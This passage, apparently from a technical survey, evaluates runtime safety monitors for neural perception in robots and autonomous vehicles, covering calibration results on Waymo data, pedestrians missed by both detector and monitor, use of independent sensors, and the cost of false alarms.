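The first experiment simulated a robot at a crossing with three pedestrians, using overhead images degraded by fog, compression and noise. For front clearance over the last step or two, random-time calibration gave bounds of 0.21 for the rolling monitor and 0.33 for the semantic one. Over 16 steps, the rolling monitor's bound grew to 2.25 because it had to cover the worst of 17 stored estimates, while the semantic monitor's bound was 0.56. A baseline that used a union bound over all stored estimates gave a bound of 6.68. Whole-run calibration raised the semantic monitor's bound to 5.61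 and reduced the share of steps it certified from 87.4 to 36.5 percent. The robot almost always kept enough clearance.

The second experiment used traffic recordings from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, with 567 test scenarios of 8.8 seconds each. The table covers three safety-critical conditions (p_s, p_τ and p_h) over the last four steps.

| Condition | Really holds | Monitor | Certified, random-time | Violations certified as safe, random-time | Certified, whole-run |
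|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p_s | 96% | semantic | 85.0% | 31.9% | 52.0% |
| p_s | 96% | rolling | 71.9% | 10.4% | 46.1% |
| p_τ | 62% | semantic | 32.6% | 7.4% | 4.3% |
| p_τ | 62% | rolling | 16.3% | 1.4% | 3.0% |
| p_h | 40% | semantic | 21.2% | 2.0% | 3.6% |
| p_h | 40% | rolling | 14.1% | 0.3% | 3.8% |

For p_s, the semantic monitor certified almost a third of the dangerous steps as safe, although 98.5 percent of its certificates were correct. This is consistent with the 90 percent guarantee, which allows a wrong bound in up to 10 percent of steps. Because p_s fails in only 4 percent of steps, a monitor could certify every violation as safe and still meet the guarantee. Whole-run calibration eliminated false certificates in the test data, but the monitor then certified only about half of all steps for p_s and almost none for p_τ.

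Hoxha and colleagues also report no false certificates for a lane-change rule, even with random-time calibration. The data contained no violations of that rule, so a false certificate was impossible. The Waymo experiment uses small bird's-eye pictures rendered from the recordings, not camera images, so it doesn't test whether the monitor detects a pedestrian who is hard to see on camera.

### When the monitor misses the same pedestrian

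Suppose an encoder produces the same features for an empty crosswalk at night and for one with a person in a dark coat. A monitor that uses only these features must give the same verdict in both cases. It either raises an alarm at every empty crosswalk at night or reports that the rule holds while the car drives towards the person. Better thresholds or more calibration data cannot change this, because the monitor's input does not distinguish the two cases.

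An inverse contract has the same problem. If the contract records that the network can miss a person in a dark coat at 9 m, the percept "none" is compatible with such a person being there, and the riskiest-state rule makes the car brake whenever it receives "none". If the contract leaves this failure out, the car doesn't brake when the network misses that person. A monitor that evaluates the crosswalk rules on the detector's labels also reports no violation if the detector misses the pedestrian in every frame, because the perceived trace then satisfies both rules.

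A monitor can catch such an error only with information that the faulty percept lacks:

| Method | Information besides the percept |
|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | the drone's own position and speed, but nothing more about the pad |
| Miao and colleagues | none |
| *Assumption Generation* | the starting position and a model of movement |
| Kapoor and colleagues | the camera image, through another encoder |
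| Hoxha and colleagues | recent images, through another encoder |

Dead reckoning is independent of the camera, but it tracks only the vehicle's own position. It can rule out a sudden jump by the aircraft to the other side of the taxiway, but it cannot detect whether someone has stepped onto a crosswalk.

A monitor with a second encoder may detect what the detector misses, since two networks can learn different features from the same data, though their errors may not be independent. If the detector misses 1 percent of pedestrians and the monitor misses 10 percent, independent errors would mean that both miss 0.1 percent. But if the monitor misses every pedestrian that the detector misses, both miss 1 percent and the monitor adds nothing. A tester therefore has to measure how often the monitor raises an alarm on the images that the detector gets wrong.

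*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) reports that much of the research on monitors concentrates on detecting inputs unlike the training data. It argues that engineers should instead judge a monitor by whether it detects wrong predictions, since some unusual images are harmless and some ordinary ones lead to errors. It also cites a comparison in which several monitors performed worse than their original papers had suggested.

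The survey by Ferreira and colleagues describes monitors that use other sensors. One compares how a network divides an image into objects with the shapes a lidar measures. Another runs the same object detector on images from a second camera and treats disagreements as possible missed objects. They consider such checks very powerful for positions and shapes, but note that simple sensor signals cannot check purely semantic judgements. A lidar can detect something at the roadside but may not show whether it is a person or a mailbox.

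Different sensors can also miss the same object. The black car that the lidar missed in Motro and Ghosh's example would also be hard for a camera to see at night. Checks over time are similarly limited, since a monitor that flags objects that disappear and reappear in the detector's output will catch intermittent misses but not a person the detector never reports.

### What a false alarm costs

The effect of a false alarm depends on what the system does next. The landing drone only takes another measurement, and the corrected cruise control took a few percent longer to travel, but the taxiing monitor aborts the run.

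Many monitors hand control to a human or trigger emergency braking. Ferreira and colleagues point out that a handover can be hazardous when a fast reaction is needed, and that an emergency stop may not be safe on a highway. A simpler backup controller would be better, but is hard to design for a vehicle that depends on the same cameras and networks to locate itself.

Even a low error rate per frame leads to frequent false alarms. A monitor that checks ten frames a second and raises a false alarm on one frame in a thousand will raise one about every 100 seconds. If the detector makes a dangerous error once in ten hours, a driver would receive about 360 false alarms for each real one, and might well start to ignore them. Requiring several alarms in a row would filter out isolated false alarms, but at 10 m/s the vehicle travels another metre before braking for every additional frame required.

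The Waymo results show the same trade-off. With random-time calibration, a car that braked whenever the semantic monitor failed to certify p_s would brake needlessly in about 12 percent of all steps, and the monitor would miss almost a third of the violations. With whole-run calibration, the monitor missed none, but the car would brake needlessly in about 44 percent of steps.
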